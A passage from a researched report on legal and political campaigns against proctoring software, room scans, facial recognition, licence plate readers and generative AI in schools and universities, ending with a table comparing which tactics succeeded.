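Linkletter worked as a learning technologist at UBC when the university moved its exams online. He says in *Remote Proctoring Through an Ethical Lens* (Linkletter, 2025) that more than 50,000 UBC students had to use Proctorio. In 2020 he objected on Twitter to how the company and its chief executive had treated a student who complained, and he posted links to the company's training videos on YouTube. According to EFF, the videos described functions with names like "Abnormal Head Movement" and "Record Room".

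Proctorio sued Linkletter on September 2, 2020, alleging that his links to the videos infringed its copyright and disclosed confidential material. EFF called the suit meritless and an attempt to silence a critic. Linkletter asked the court to dismiss it under a British Columbia law that protects people who speak on matters of public interest. The Ubyssey reported that after three postponements, a judge dismissed two parts of the claim in March 2022 but let the rest go ahead, including the part about seven tweets that linked to the videos. The province's Court of Appeal rejected Linkletter's appeal in 2023, and the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case in January 2024.

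The case ended without a trial in November 2025, more than five years after it began. Proctorio agreed to have the entire suit dismissed, but an injunction against Linkletter remained in place. According to Downes (2025), a Canadian education technology commentator, Linkletter says the injunction does not stop him from linking to public videos or criticizing the company. The settlement's terms are confidential, but *Former UBC employee and exam monitoring software company settle lawsuit* (Friesen, 2025) reports that both sides said no money changed hands. Linkletter wrote that the case had cost his life savings "ten times over". Donors and UBC's staff association paid for his defence once he no longer could.

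The suit did not protect Proctorio's position at UBC, where the senates restricted the software six months after the suit began. It may have hurt the company, since the student union praised Linkletter by name when it announced the first faculties' decisions, and an Australian professor withdrew from a conference series over Proctorio's treatment of him. The suit's effect on other critics is harder to measure, because people who decide not to post leave no record. An employee at another university considering sharing a vendor's training material could see that the vendor might keep them in court for five years, even if it lost the university as a customer.

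Erik Johnson, a student at Miami University, filed a federal suit against Proctorio and withdrew it a year later with a joint statement, according to Proctorio's *Legal Update*. He had also made the records request that revealed the company had offered UBC a free year.

### Why testing bodies went back to exam centres

In 2026 two large testing bodies ended most of their remote exams because of cheating. The Law School Admission Council, which runs the LSAT entrance test for American law schools, announced in February that nearly all candidates would take the test in person from August. Susan Krinsky, a senior executive at the council, said the aim was the "long-term security and integrity of the test" (TaxProf Blog, 2026). The decision followed a scandal over cheating services in the remote test in mainland China, according to ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after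 China cheating scandal*.

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, which is based in Britain and has more than 500,000 students, moved most of its exams back to test centres from March 2026. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said cheating systems were outpacing the safeguards, The Decoder reported in *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams*. Neither body gave students' privacy as a reason, but both decisions support a claim that student campaigns had made since 2020, that remote supervision cannot reliably stop a determined cheat.

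Unreliable technology was a third problem. California's February 2025 bar exam, which candidates could take remotely or in person, had so many technical failures that the state bar sued the vendor, ProctorU. According to ABA Journal's *California State Bar settles suit with vendor over troubled exam*, ProctorU settled for $5.25 million and gave up an unpaid invoice for $1.36 million. Unlike the students who signed petitions, the state bar had a contract to sue on and losses it could count.

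Both testing bodies still allow remote exams in limited cases, including for candidates with certain medical needs. If they supervise those exams with the usual software, many of the candidates will probably be people it serves worst. Candidates who cannot travel may still prefer a remote exam with this software to no exam.

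## Proctoring and face scans in court

Students who could not persuade a university to drop proctoring software could still sue under laws passed for other purposes. Unlike a petition, a lawsuit can lead to an order forcing the university to stop. But lawsuits had gone badly for campaigners elsewhere. A New York judge dismissed the Lockport families' case as moot, and Proctorio's suit against Ian Linkletter kept him in court for five years. The suits over proctoring did somewhat better, although an appeals court vacated the best-known student victory less than sixteen months after the ruling.

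### A bedroom scan in Cleveland

In spring 2021 Aaron Ogletree was studying chemistry at Cleveland State University, a public university in Ohio that had moved most classes online because of the pandemic. In *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), Judge J. Philip Calabrese of the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio set out the facts of Ogletree's case and noted that the two sides largely agreed on them. In January Ogletree objected to a passage in his chemistry syllabus that let the professor and proctors ask any student to show their surroundings before, during or after an exam. The professor removed it three days later.

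On February 17, about two hours before a test, the university's testing office told Ogletree by email that a proctor would check his ID, his surroundings and his materials. He replied that confidential tax papers were scattered around his work area and he had no time to secure them. Students had to take remote tests alone and uninterrupted. Ogletree's mother and two siblings were at home, and he testified that his bedroom was the only suitable room. He panned his camera around it when the proctor asked him to. The scan took less than a minute, perhaps only ten seconds, and the proctor testified that she saw no tax papers. An outside vendor kept the recording.

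Cleveland State had no written policy that required or recommended room scans. The proctor did them because her supervisor had told her to, and she assumed they were mandatory unless the professor said otherwise. No student had ever refused. She testified that if one did, she would let the student take the test and inform the professor.

Other students taking the test could also see the scan. Honorlock, one of the proctoring companies the university used, said in its *Room Scans FAQs* (2022) that it had played no part in Ogletree's exam and that its platform never shows one student's scan to another. It added that students could see each other's scans when an instructor supervises a group over ordinary video-conferencing software.

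### Why the judge called the scan a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It applies to Cleveland State because the university is public, but it does not bind private universities or proctoring companies. Under Supreme Court precedent, the government conducts a search when it violates an expectation of privacy that a person actually has and that society accepts as reasonable.

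The university argued that Ogletree's expectation of privacy was unreasonable because room scans were standard across the industry and students routinely accepted them. It cited a 1986 decision in which the Supreme Court allowed police to look for marijuana plants from an aircraft because flights overhead had become routine. Calabrese answered that anyone flying past could have seen the plants, while a room scan shows places that outsiders cannot see without a warrant or an invitation. Ogletree was the only student on record who had objected, but Calabrese reasoned that other students' compliance could not settle whether the scans invaded the privacy of the home.

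The university had a stronger argument based on *Wyman v. James*, a 1971 case about a mother on welfare who refused a home visit from her caseworker. The Supreme Court held that such a visit was not a search, because she could refuse it and would only lose her benefits. Cleveland State argued that its scans were less intrusive, since no official entered the home and the student chose the room and pointed the camera, and that losing a test was less serious than losing welfare payments.

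Calabrese limited *Wyman* to programmes that make a benefit depend on the same consensual check for every recipient. At Cleveland State, whether a student faced a scan depended on the professor and the proctor, and the consequences of refusing were uncertain. A higher court could have disagreed with him. If the proctor's testimony was right, a student could refuse the scan and still take the test, which is less pressure than the mother in *Wyman* faced. But she knew what she would lose by refusing, while the university's rules did not state the consequences for Ogletree.

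### How the judge weighed privacy against exam security

A search is lawful if it is reasonable. Ogletree's lawyers relied on the Supreme Court's test for searches of pupils suspected of breaking a school rule, but nobody suspected Ogletree of anything. Calabrese instead used the test for searches that serve a need other than law enforcement and target no particular suspect, such as drug tests for school athletes. He decided three of that test's four parts in Ogletree's favour.

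The privacy interest was strong because the scan showed the inside of a home. The university cited cases upholding drug testing in schools, but Calabrese replied that those cases concerned children in a school's custody, while Ogletree was an adult who had enrolled by choice.

The severity of the intrusion was a closer question. Calabrese called the scan "minimally intrusive" because it was brief and Ogletree controlled the camera. He still decided this factor in Ogletree's favor, because the pandemic had limited Ogletree's options and the university used scans inconsistently. Until the email arrived that morning, Ogletree had also reasonably believed that the professor's change to the syllabus meant he would not face a scan.

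The university won on the importance of its purpose. Ogletree himself accepted that it had a legitimate interest in honest exams.

But the university had little evidence that room scans prevented cheating. Ogletree pointed out that students did not have to stay on camera throughout a test, so they could leave notes or a phone in another room. The university mentioned deterrence but offered little else. It also let professors decide whether to use scans, which suggested that scans were not essential. A year later, New York's education commissioner banned facial recognition in schools for a similar reason, partly because nobody could show that it prevented violence.

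### Why the order protected one student

Calabrese ruled on August 22, 2022, but at first ordered only that the lawyers confer about what should happen next. The campaign group Fight for the Future called the decision a "major victory" (Michigan Public, 2022). Some universities treated the decision as a general rule. In a newsletter titled *Room Scanning During Remote Testing Ruled Unconstitutional*, the University of Vermont's compliance office told staff who had been asking students for room scans that they "must stop". A trial judge's decision in Ohio was not binding in Vermont, so students there were protected by their university's caution.

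Ogletree then asked for an injunction that would protect every student at Cleveland State, but on December 20 Calabrese granted one that protected only him. It barred the university from scanning his room unless it offered him a reasonable alternative or he expressly consented.

The judge gave several reasons for stopping there. American courts do not usually grant relief to people who are not parties to a case, and Ogletree had sued alone. The record contained no other complaints about room scans and no evidence that other students had been scanned without their consent. Ogletree's circumstances, such as the changed syllabus, had also affected the result. A class action, which one person brings on behalf of a group, might have avoided some of these problems, but its lawyers would have needed to show that the other students' situations were similar enough.

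Calabrese noted that other students might rely on his reasoning in their own cases, but few were likely to sue. A student would have to find a lawyer and go to court over a scan lasting seconds, and the Eleventh Amendment bars damages against a state university in federal court.

The university had offered to exempt Ogletree until the case ended and argued that he therefore needed no injunction. Calabrese replied that constitutional rights "do not depend on the grace of Cleveland State".

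The university did win one correction. In the August opinion, the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio had stated as fact that Cleveland State would not let Ogletree take his tests on campus. The university objected that it had offered him on-campus testing. It considered the offer decisive because, in its view, a student who could have gone to campus had chosen to be scanned at home. In the December opinion, the judge attributed the statement to Ogletree's complaint but did not change the outcome.

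### How the appeal ended

Both sides appealed, as the docket in PacerMonitor's *Original Case* (2022) shows. Lawyers expected the appeal to set an important precedent on online exams. In Bloomberg Law's *Virtual Exam Case Primes Privacy Fight on College Room Scans* (2023), one said that later lawsuits would cite the appeals court's decision whichever way it went.

The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, never decided whether a room scan is an unreasonable search. According to Honorlock, the court granted the university's motion to vacate the judgment on December 4, 2023, dismissed the appeals and told the lower court to dismiss the complaint. Benne, in the law review article *The Constitution and Online Exams*, attributes this to procedural reasons. Appeals courts often vacate a judgment when the dispute has become moot, and the injunction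 could matter only while Ogletree was a student. If mootness was the reason, the narrow injunction made the judgment easier to vacate.

The judgment therefore binds nobody, not even Cleveland State. Lawyers can still quote Calabrese's reasoning, but a vacated ruling carries little weight. The University of Utah petition of September 2024 cited the case to argue that room scans are illegal, nine months after the Sixth Circuit vacated the judgment.

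### What Cleveland State does now

Cleveland State still allows room scans. It began rewriting its rules on September 1, 2022, ten days after the first ruling, with an email to students and faculty about remote exams. Its *Proctoring Guidelines for Faculty* let a professor require a scan wherever the student takes the test, but the professor must make this very clear in the syllabus. The university treats a student who takes the test at home as having consented to the scan.

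The new rules address most of the facts that hurt the university in court. Professors may not use Zoom or similar platforms that would let students see one another's rooms. Only officials with a legitimate need may watch a scan. Cleveland State University's *Proctoring Guidelines for Students* lists other places to take the exam, including the campus testing centre, the university library and public libraries, though most require at least 48 hours' notice.

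This is a real improvement for students who live near campus and can plan ahead, but it would have helped Ogletree less because he said his health kept him from campus. Professors don't have to offer a different kind of test unless a student has an approved accommodation, such as for a disability. Benne argues that courts should examine consent closely here because teachers have power over students, and should require that students know they have the right to refuse. Cleveland State's students know the rule, but it only lets them choose between a scan at home and a scan somewhere else.

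Other public universities in Ohio have also written rules. Bowling Green State University's *Proctoring Remote Exams* treats taking an exam at home as consent in nearly the same words as Cleveland State's policy, which suggests that one copied the other or both used the same legal advice. Wright State University's *Online Proctoring Software and Services* is more generous, since students may opt out of software proctoring unless they do so to gain an improper advantage, and being flagged as suspicious does not by itself prove misconduct.

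### Illinois: universities as financial institutions

The Fourth Amendment applies only to public universities, while the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers private bodies and exempts state and local government. Under the act, a company must tell people in writing that it is collecting a biometric identifier, such as a scan of face geometry, and obtain their written consent. Individuals can sue, and if they win they can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus legal fees. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that they can sue without showing harm beyond the violation itself.

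That combination attracts lawyers, who can bring a case for thousands of people at once. Employers had already faced many suits over fingerprint time clocks when students began suing over proctoring in early 2021. In *Exam Proctoring Software Targeted in New Wave of BIPA Class Action Litigation*, the law firm Faegre Drinker advised universities to find out whether they used such software in Illinois and what liability terms their vendor contracts contained. Privacy petitions had rarely forced university lawyers to ask those questions.

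Most of the suits against universities failed because the act exempts financial institutions that are subject to Title V of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 federal law that protects the privacy of customers' financial information. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated universities as financial institutions because they lend money to students and help administer federal loans.

Cody Powell, a former student at DePaul University in Chicago, claimed that Respondus Monitor had captured data about his face and eyes during exams without his consent. According to Bloomberg Law's *DePaul Defeats Biometric Privacy Lawsuit Over Online Proctor* (2022), a federal judge ruled that DePaul was exempt. Judges had dismissed similar suits against Northwestern and Bradley universities earlier that year.

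The reasoning follows the text of the act, though the result is strange. The Illinois legislature probably had banks in mind, but the exemption covers the whole institution and not just its financial records, so a university that makes student loans is exempt from the biometric law even when it scans faces during a chemistry test. The federal law that applies instead was written for financial information and gives students no right to sue.

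One university failed to get its case dismissed at the outset. Brittney Harvey sued Resurrection University, later Oak Point University, over the same software. In August 2022, a federal judge ruled that it was too early to tell whether the school was exempt, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oak Point University Must Face Remote Testing Biometrics Suit* (2022). A judge can dismiss a case at that stage only if the exemption is already clear, and this judge wanted to know more about the school first.

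Proctoring vendors could not claim to be lenders. Respondus, which makes the software in both cases, failed to get the main claims against it dismissed in 2022 and later settled with a class of test-takers for several million dollars. Such a settlement compensates people for past scans and gives a company a reason to improve its consent forms. The scans can continue, because the act permits them once a person agrees in writing, and a student who needs to pass the exam will usually agree.

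In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company could violate the act anew with every scan, which exposed some employers to potentially ruinous damages. The legislature responded with an amendment, which the governor signed in August 2024. It limits each person to a single recovery for repeated scans by the same company but leaves the right to sue in place.

### A complaint to an attorney general

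In December 2020, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, filed a consumer-protection complaint with the attorney general of the District of Columbia against Respondus, ProctorU, Proctorio, Examity and Honorlock. The complaint did not need a student plaintiff. According to EPIC's *Bloomberg Law* (2023), a summary of a news report, the central accusation was that the companies collected excessive personal data, including biometric identifiers. Michigan Public reported that EPIC also called the companies' data practices deceptive.

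The complaint was attractive because it named five of the largest vendors at once, whereas a student's suit against one university would not affect the vendor's other customers. It also relied on consumer law, which covers how a company treats the public, so EPIC did not have to show that a vendor was part of the government or lacked a particular consent form.

But the attorney general did not have to act on the complaint, and brought no public case against the five companies. EPIC's filing created no duty that a student could enforce, though it added to public criticism of the industry during the first winter of the pandemic, when universities were deciding whether to renew their licences.

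### California's law on test-takers' data

California wrote a new rule for proctoring vendors instead of relying on general consumer law. The Student Test Taker Privacy Protection Act, signed in September 2022, applies to businesses that provide proctoring services in an educational setting. They may collect, keep, use and disclose only the personal information they strictly need to provide the service, with exceptions for purposes such as complying with other laws and defending legal claims.

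The act closes the gap that let McGraw-Hill put Proctorio into its textbook platform after a university refused to buy the software. A vendor has the same duty whoever its customer is, including when it sells through a publisher. The act also rules out some uses unrelated to the exam, such as using recordings of students for marketing.

The law's weak point is the word "necessary". A company that sells eye tracking can say it needs video of a student's eyes to provide that service. The law does not ban any method of supervision, and a judge would have to decide whether "service" means a fair exam or whatever the vendor sells.

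Enforcement is also weak. The Electronic Frontier Foundation supported a version of the bill that would have let students sue, but the enacted law has no private right of action. Enforcement therefore falls mainly to the attorney general and local prosecutors, who can bring cases over unlawful business practices under California's general competition law. Individuals can normally sue under that law only if they have lost money or property, which a student whose bedroom appears in a video has not. Illinois has a better way to enforce its law, although California's rule governing vendors is better.

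### Marseille and Nice

French campaigners used a general law to stop facial recognition before schools used it on students. In December 2018 the regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur approved a trial at the entrances of two high schools, the Lycée Ampère in Marseille and the Lycée Les Eucalyptus in Nice. Cameras supplied by Cisco would compare student volunteers' faces with stored templates and let them in. Other students would go through a different entrance check.

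The trial was milder than Lockport's system, which scanned every face in the corridor without asking permission. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and the civil rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme still challenged it in the Marseille administrative court in early 2019. A parents' federation and the education branch of the CGT trade union joined them.

They relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which had applied since May 2018. It prohibits the use of biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest. Consent counts only if a person gives it freely. Even with consent, an organization may process only the data it needs.

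The region had asked France's data protection authority, the CNIL, for its opinion, and in October 2019 the CNIL replied that the plan was neither necessary nor proportionate. The region wanted faster and safer entry, which the CNIL said much less intrusive means, such as checking badges, could achieve. The CNIL did not need to find that the software made errors or treated some students worse than others.

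The court annulled the region's decision on February 27, 2020. It found that the region had exceeded its powers, because the head of each school is responsible for supervising students. It also found that the plan violated the GDPR. Because students are under the authority of the people who asked for their consent, the region needed safeguards to make that consent free and informed, and it had not provided enough. The region also had not shown that badge checks, with ordinary cameras if necessary, would be inadequate.

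The Marseille case differs most from the Ohio one on consent. Cleveland State's rules infer consent from a student's choice of where to take a test, while the Marseille judges doubted even a volunteer's signed agreement because the school was asking for it.

French procedure also gave the campaigners a broader remedy. Associations could challenge the region's decision itself, and an annulment removes that decision for everyone. Ogletree could sue only after the scan, but the associations did not need to find a student whom the cameras had already scanned, and a plaintiff's graduation could not end their case.

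No higher court has reversed the judgment, and the region never put the gates into service. The ruling annulled one plan rather than banning facial recognition in every French school, so another authority could try to design a better one, though the GDPR would still apply. French politics has also not moved quickly in the industry's favour. When parliament allowed software to analyze security footage for the 2024 Paris Olympics, it explicitly excluded facial recognition.

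## School boards in 2026: votes against licence plate readers and generative AI

Lockport's school board never yielded to its opponents, so they had to turn to the state legislature. In the autumn of 2026, several school boards and district offices restricted technology themselves. Some acted against licence plate readers and others against generative AI, software such as Google's Gemini that writes text or makes images on request. Google is a frontier developer, unlike the firms that sold cameras to Lockport or proctoring software to universities.

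### Fairfax County forbids cameras it did not have

On September 24, 2026, the Fairfax County School Board in Virginia, which runs a district of 177,000 students outside Washington, voted unanimously to keep automated licence plate readers off its property. These cameras photograph each passing vehicle, convert the number plate to text and store it with the time and place. Police can check the plates against a list of wanted cars or look up where a particular car has been. Flock Safety, the company at the centre of the dispute, also lets police departments search one another's records if they agree to share them. An officer in another state could therefore use records from a camera at a school gate to learn which cars arrive there every morning.

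The motion forbids the "installation, procurement, or leasing" of plate readers on property the board owns (Lopez, 2026, *School board bans Flock-style license plate readers on FCPS property*). It does not affect the district's indoor video cameras, its speed cameras or the school bus cameras that catch drivers passing a stopped bus. Officials stressed that the district had no plate readers and no plans for any.

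Kyle McDaniel, the board's vice chair, introduced the motion, and Sandy Anderson seconded it. McDaniel said constituents had raised "significant civil liberties and privacy concerns", but he mainly argued that policing was not the district's job. "We are not a police department," he said, adding that the budget should go on education. This meant he did not have to argue about whether plate readers solve crimes. Monica Wallace had similarly avoided arguing about whether Lockport's cameras worked by asking who should decide.

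The vote was also easy because Fairfax's board had bought nothing, whereas Lockport's had already chosen its system when residents began to object. Nearby governments had already acted against the cameras. After residents worried about privacy and misuse lobbied the county, its Board of Supervisors had paused new Flock cameras earlier in September until a committee meeting on October 20, though it had planned none for that period. On September 15, neighbouring Arlington County voted to stop using Flock cameras, according to *Arlington County Votes to End Use of Flock Cameras* (Williams, 2026).

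The school board cannot tell the county police what to do, so they may still put a reader on the public road outside a school. The motion, as Lopez reports its wording, covers acquiring the cameras but not using their data, so a school official could presumably still ask the police when a suspended student's car had passed by.

On November 17, the supervisors approved stricter rules for police use of licence plate readers by 6 votes to 4. According to Fairfax County's *Board approves new restrictions on Automated License Plate Reader technology* (2026), the rules govern stationary readers "operated by or accessible to" the county police. The words "accessible to" should bring in cameras that belong to someone else if the police can use them. The word "stationary" seems to leave out readers mounted on patrol cars. The supervisors were regulating a tool that the police already used, and their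 vote was much closer than the school board's.

### Los Angeles, New York City and Frederick County

Three districts restricted generative AI within about five weeks of one another, in quite different ways.

| District | Who may not use it | Length | Exceptions | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Students in all grades | The 2026–27 school year | An earlier exception for trained students aged 13 and over is suspended | District administration |
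| New York City | Students through eighth grade | One year | Some products already common in the lower grades | City administration |
| Frederick County | Students from pre-kindergarten through twelfth grade | No end date announced | Lessons about AI; accommodations for disabilities | Elected school board, 6–1 |

Before September, students in Los Angeles, the country's second-largest school system, could use approved AI tools if they were at least 13, had completed lessons on digital citizenship and had reviewed the district's policy on responsible use. On September 2, the district confirmed by email that it had withdrawn that access while it reviewed teaching uses and safeguards, according to *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (Merod, 2026). A committee on generative AI first met the same day, so the restriction came before any recommendation. The administration set the restriction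 itself and can presumably lift it without a vote, whereas New York State's moratorium on biometric technology could end only after a state report.

New York City announced its ban on the same day. A coalition there had campaigned for a two-year moratorium and got one year, for elementary and middle schools only. *NY & LA limit screentime, genAI in schools* (2026), by Illinois Families for Public Schools, a Chicago parent group in the same movement, reports that the coalition welcomed the decision but was apprehensive about its "many carve-outs". High schools may run pilot programmes, and some products already widespread in the lower grades may stay. The carve-outs may matter more than the missing year, because a ban that exempts the most widely used products has the least effect where children use AI most. When the year ends, the coalition will have to win again, as opponents of facial recognition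 had to in Colorado in 2025.

Frederick County, northwest of Washington, reversed its policy on students' use of AI in October. Since the start of the school year, the district had let middle and high school students use Gemini with a teacher's permission, while it blocked other AI platforms on school devices. TechSpot's *School district makes dramatic U-turn on AI* (2026) reports that the board first considered a ban for younger students only and then extended it through high school. One member was frustrated that the district had rolled out Gemini without warning parents. Members also worried about AI-generated images being used to bully classmates, bad mental health advice, and teachers' inability to turn Gemini off on students' devices.

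Scott Murphy, the district's director of curriculum and instruction, defended the choice of Gemini, saying it was the only tool evaluated that met the state's safety and privacy standards. The ban has a real drawback, because students who want a chatbot will still find one on a phone or home computer, and it may be one that nobody has vetted. Some parents objected that such a broad ban would leave students less prepared for college, while many others supported it because children can use AI as a crutch. Justin Heid, president of the local education association, said several teachers were already going back to pencil and paper because they feared that students would have AI do their work.

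### The Chicago pledge

Campaigners in Chicago tried to secure a rule before the school board members who would vote on it took office. On November 3, 2026, the city elected all 21 members of the board for the first time. Illinois Families for Public Schools, which lobbies for student privacy, asked every candidate to sign a pledge. *Should Chicago's school board ban AI for three years?* (Koumpilova, 2026) reports that Cassie Creswell, who runs the group, wanted to use the election to extract commitments.

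Signers committed themselves to four things, set out on the group's scorecard, Illinois Families for Public Schools' *CPS Board Candidates* (2026):

- a three-year moratorium on generative AI, with public input on a policy before any use restarts;
- a chief privacy officer who reports to the district's chief executive;
- limits on screen time in every grade, with no personal devices before third grade;
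- a prohibition on collecting face scans, fingerprints or voiceprints, except where a student's disability plan requires it.

The moratorium would cover teachers as well as students, so it is broader than the three bans already in force. The biometric clause would fill a gap in state law, because the Illinois act that let students sue over proctoring exempts local government. The clause would also cover Amira, an AI reading tutor that records children as they read aloud and is already used in some Chicago elementary schools.

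The campaign's main evidence was a 2026 report from the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, which concluded that the present risks of generative AI in children's education overshadow its benefits. By contrast, the state board of education's 400-page guide, published in July, treats AI as a means to inform teaching, leaves its purposes to be decided locally, and includes no moratorium.

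District officials disputed the campaign's facts. In Axios' *School board candidates split on AI use limits* (2026), Creswell said the district was about to put a homework-writing chatbot on every high school student's laptop. District spokesperson Mary Ann Fergus called such claims "inaccurate and highly misleading" and said the district was not installing chatbots for high school students. She described Amira as an evidence-based supplement. In Illinois Families for Public Schools' *Comments at the Aug. 27th Chicago Board of Education meeting*, a board member of the group describes a "messy, confusing reversal" the previous week on a plan to give high school students Gemini. If that account is right, the district dropped the plan within weeks of the pledge's launch and before anyone had voted. The timing suggests the pressure helped, though the district may have had other reasons.

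By early September, 24 of 46 candidates had signed the pledge, one had refused and 21 had not answered. One of those 21, Victor Henderson, a candidate for board president, told Axios that he would not sign because he feared the pledge would hold back students' knowledge of the technology. Koumpilova reports a similar objection from other candidates and officials, who thought the pledge would deny teachers useful tools.

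### What the election produced

Jessica Biggs, who had signed the pledge, won the presidency. *Chicago School Board Election Results* (Kelleher, 2026), published early on November 4, gives an incomplete count. Compared with the scorecard, it shows that signers had won six of the twelve contests from the presidency to district 6A and led narrowly in two more, while non-signers had won three and led in one. Che "Rhymefest" Smith, another signer, kept his seat in district 10A.

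These results are weak evidence that the pledge won votes. Both Biggs and her rival Hilario Dominguez had signed it, as had all three candidates in district 4A, so voters in those two races could not use it to choose between candidates. In districts 1A and 5A, challengers who had not signed beat sitting members who had, but the winners outspent the sitting members by about six to one and nine to one, respectively.

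The pledge did better at winning support from both allies and opponents of the Chicago Teachers Union, the main divide in the city's school politics. Most union-backed candidates signed, and so did Biggs, one of the slim majority that Kelleher counts as opposed to the union. Colorado's 2025 bill also drew support from both parties, but support from both sides may matter more in Chicago, because neither has a secure majority. Chalkbeat's *Chicago just voted for its first elected school board* (2026) reports that groups favouring school choice backed most of the presumed winners, and that the alliances among them are not yet settled.

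The Chicago pledge was easy to sign because candidates could take a position on AI without changing their other positions, whereas Jim Shultz had called for voting down Lockport's whole school budget. The pledge is not a binding rule, though, because the only penalty for breaking it is losing votes at a later election.

By September 4, according to Illinois Families, 13 of the outgoing board's 21 members had signed the pledge. The group pointed out that this majority did not have to wait for the new board in January, but three months later they had adopted no moratorium. *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens* (Kelleher, 2026) reports that the district says it is still drafting a policy with help from the Council of the Great City Schools, an association of large urban districts. Some members may have seen less urgency once the Gemini plan was gone. CBS News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents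 over AI in schools* (2026) lists Chicago among the districts that block generative AI, but administrators control that block, whereas the members had promised a three-year moratorium.

### Google ties its search engine to AI

In November 2026, a month after Frederick County's vote, Google announced that schools that turned off its AI tools would also lose access to Google Search (Rogelberg, 2026, *'America's youth are now nothing more than a business opportunity'*). The tools include Gemini and AI Overview, the machine-written summary above search results. A district that had banned generative AI would have to give up the search engine, accept the features, or find a way to block them itself.

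Students, teachers and parents protested outside a Google office in Chicago on November 11. *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) reports that by December 1 district leaders and policymakers elsewhere were objecting too. Los Angeles set its own filters to remove Google's AI summaries from search results. On December 3 Chicago's chief information officer, Ed Wagner, told a board committee that his office would update its filters that night, test them for a week and then apply them across the district. He was also talking to other search providers.

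Filtering lets a district comply with its own rule without Google's agreement. But the district's staff must maintain the filter and may have to rebuild it whenever Google changes how the summaries appear. McGraw-Hill at least promised Michigan-Dearborn to remove Proctorio from its textbook platform, whereas Google has made its AI features a condition of using a product that schools already rely on.

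Some parents have therefore sued the developer. On December 1 four law firms and advocacy groups filed a class action in a federal court in Marshall, Texas, against Google, its parent company Alphabet and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs want the court to order Google to disable AI features in its education products. The parents come from eight states, according to Associated Press' *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026). Such an order would apply to schools that no board vote can reach, including those whose boards want Gemini. A district that had chosen Gemini on safety grounds, as Frederick had before its reversal, could reasonably object that parents in another state had overruled it.

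### Whom a district rule binds

A district's ban on generative AI limits what staff may assign, what students may open on a school device, and what administrators may buy or switch on. It applies to people who work or study in the district, and their superiors usually enforce it. If the superintendent ignores a board's ban, the board can discipline or replace the superintendent. A parent has no clear way to enforce the ban in court unless a district rule or some other law provides one.

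These rules impose no duties on Google, such as testing Gemini on children, reporting incidents, explaining how it trained the model or giving teachers a way to turn it off. Google can still offer Gemini to neighbouring districts and change its terms for everyone, as it did in November. Laws that directly bind developers impose some duties of this kind, but school boards cannot pass such laws. Fairfax's motion is similarly limited because it keeps Flock's cameras off school land but does not stop the company from supplying police nearby.

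A district can still bargain as a customer, and a large one may get concessions that a petition would not. But the seller has the advantage when it also supplies the search engine children use every day.

### Early signs of compliance

The bans are only weeks or months old, so there is little evidence on compliance. Los Angeles enforces its rule partly by blocking AI tools on student devices, but the block doesn't cover students' own phones. In Frederick County, teachers who could not turn Gemini off had to rely on the district's central office. Some have returned to paper, which works regardless of the software.

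AI built into other products will be harder to exclude than a standalone chatbot. Creswell told Chicago's board in August that Schoolinks, a college and career planning app used in the district, advertises built-in generative AI agents but does not appear in the district's AI guidebook. A moratorium on "generative AI" would presumably cover the app, but the district could enforce it only if someone noticed the AI features.

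Chicago's record with an older rule is not encouraging either. For more than five years, Illinois has required districts to sign written agreements with any vendor that receives student data and to post them publicly. By the campaign's count, about two-thirds of the products in Chicago's database had no agreement listed, and Khan Academy and the district's own student information system were missing from the database. The campaign was arguing for a privacy officer, and some agreements may exist but not be posted. Even so, the posting rule is far easier to follow than a ban on AI, because staff need only publish a document.

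## Which tactics worked, which failed, and why

Campaigners used similar tactics in the campaigns they won and lost. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign stopped using Proctorio after a petition, but a petition in Lockport changed nothing. The outcomes differ more clearly by who made the decision and whether that body had already bought the technology.

| Target | Who decided | Main tactics | Outcome | Who could enforce it | End of 2026 |
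|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockport's cameras | School board | Petition, newspaper column, call to reject the budget | Board kept the system | Nobody | Off, because of the state law |
| Facial recognition in New York schools | Legislature, then education commissioner | Records request, press, lawsuit, coalition | Moratorium in 2020, ban by order in 2023 | Education department | In force, but a commissioner can lift it |
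| Facial recognition in Colorado schools | Legislature | A senator's bill in 2022, lobbying by both sides in 2025 | Moratorium on new contracts, then limits with safety exceptions | Nobody named in 2022, any aggrieved party since 2025 | In force, and districts may buy |
| Proctorio at Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Administration | Petition | Licence lapsed in 2021 | Nobody | University may buy again |
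| Proctorio at British Columbia (UBC) | Academic senates | Student union lobbying | Limits on automated proctoring | The university | Some spending on Proctorio continues |
| Proctorio at Colorado Boulder | Administration | Petition, faculty review | Campus licence lapsed in 2024 | Nobody | Departments may still buy it |
| Room scans at Cleveland State | Federal courts | One student's lawsuit | Injunction for him alone | The student | Vacated, and scans continue |
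| Proctoring in Illinois | Courts | Class actions | One vendor settled, most universities were exempt | People scanned without consent | Law in force, with lower damages |
| Face scans at two French high schools | Administrative court | Lawsuit by associations | Plan annulled | The court | Gates never went into service |
| Plate readers in Fairfax County | School board | Residents' complaints, a member's motion | Ban | The board | In force |
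| Generative AI in New York City | City administration | Parent coalition, council members' letter | One-year ban through eighth grade | The administration | In force for this school year |
| Generative AI in Frederick County | School board | Complaints from parents and board members | Ban in all grades | The board | In force |
| Generative AI in Chicago | School board | Election pledge | No moratorium so far | Voters | New board takes over in January |

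Most of the rules came from bodies that had not bought the technology: two legislatures, the senates at UBC, a French court, and a Fairfax board that had no plate readers. When the buyer decided, it usually let the licence expire or changed nothing.

### Finding a different decision-maker

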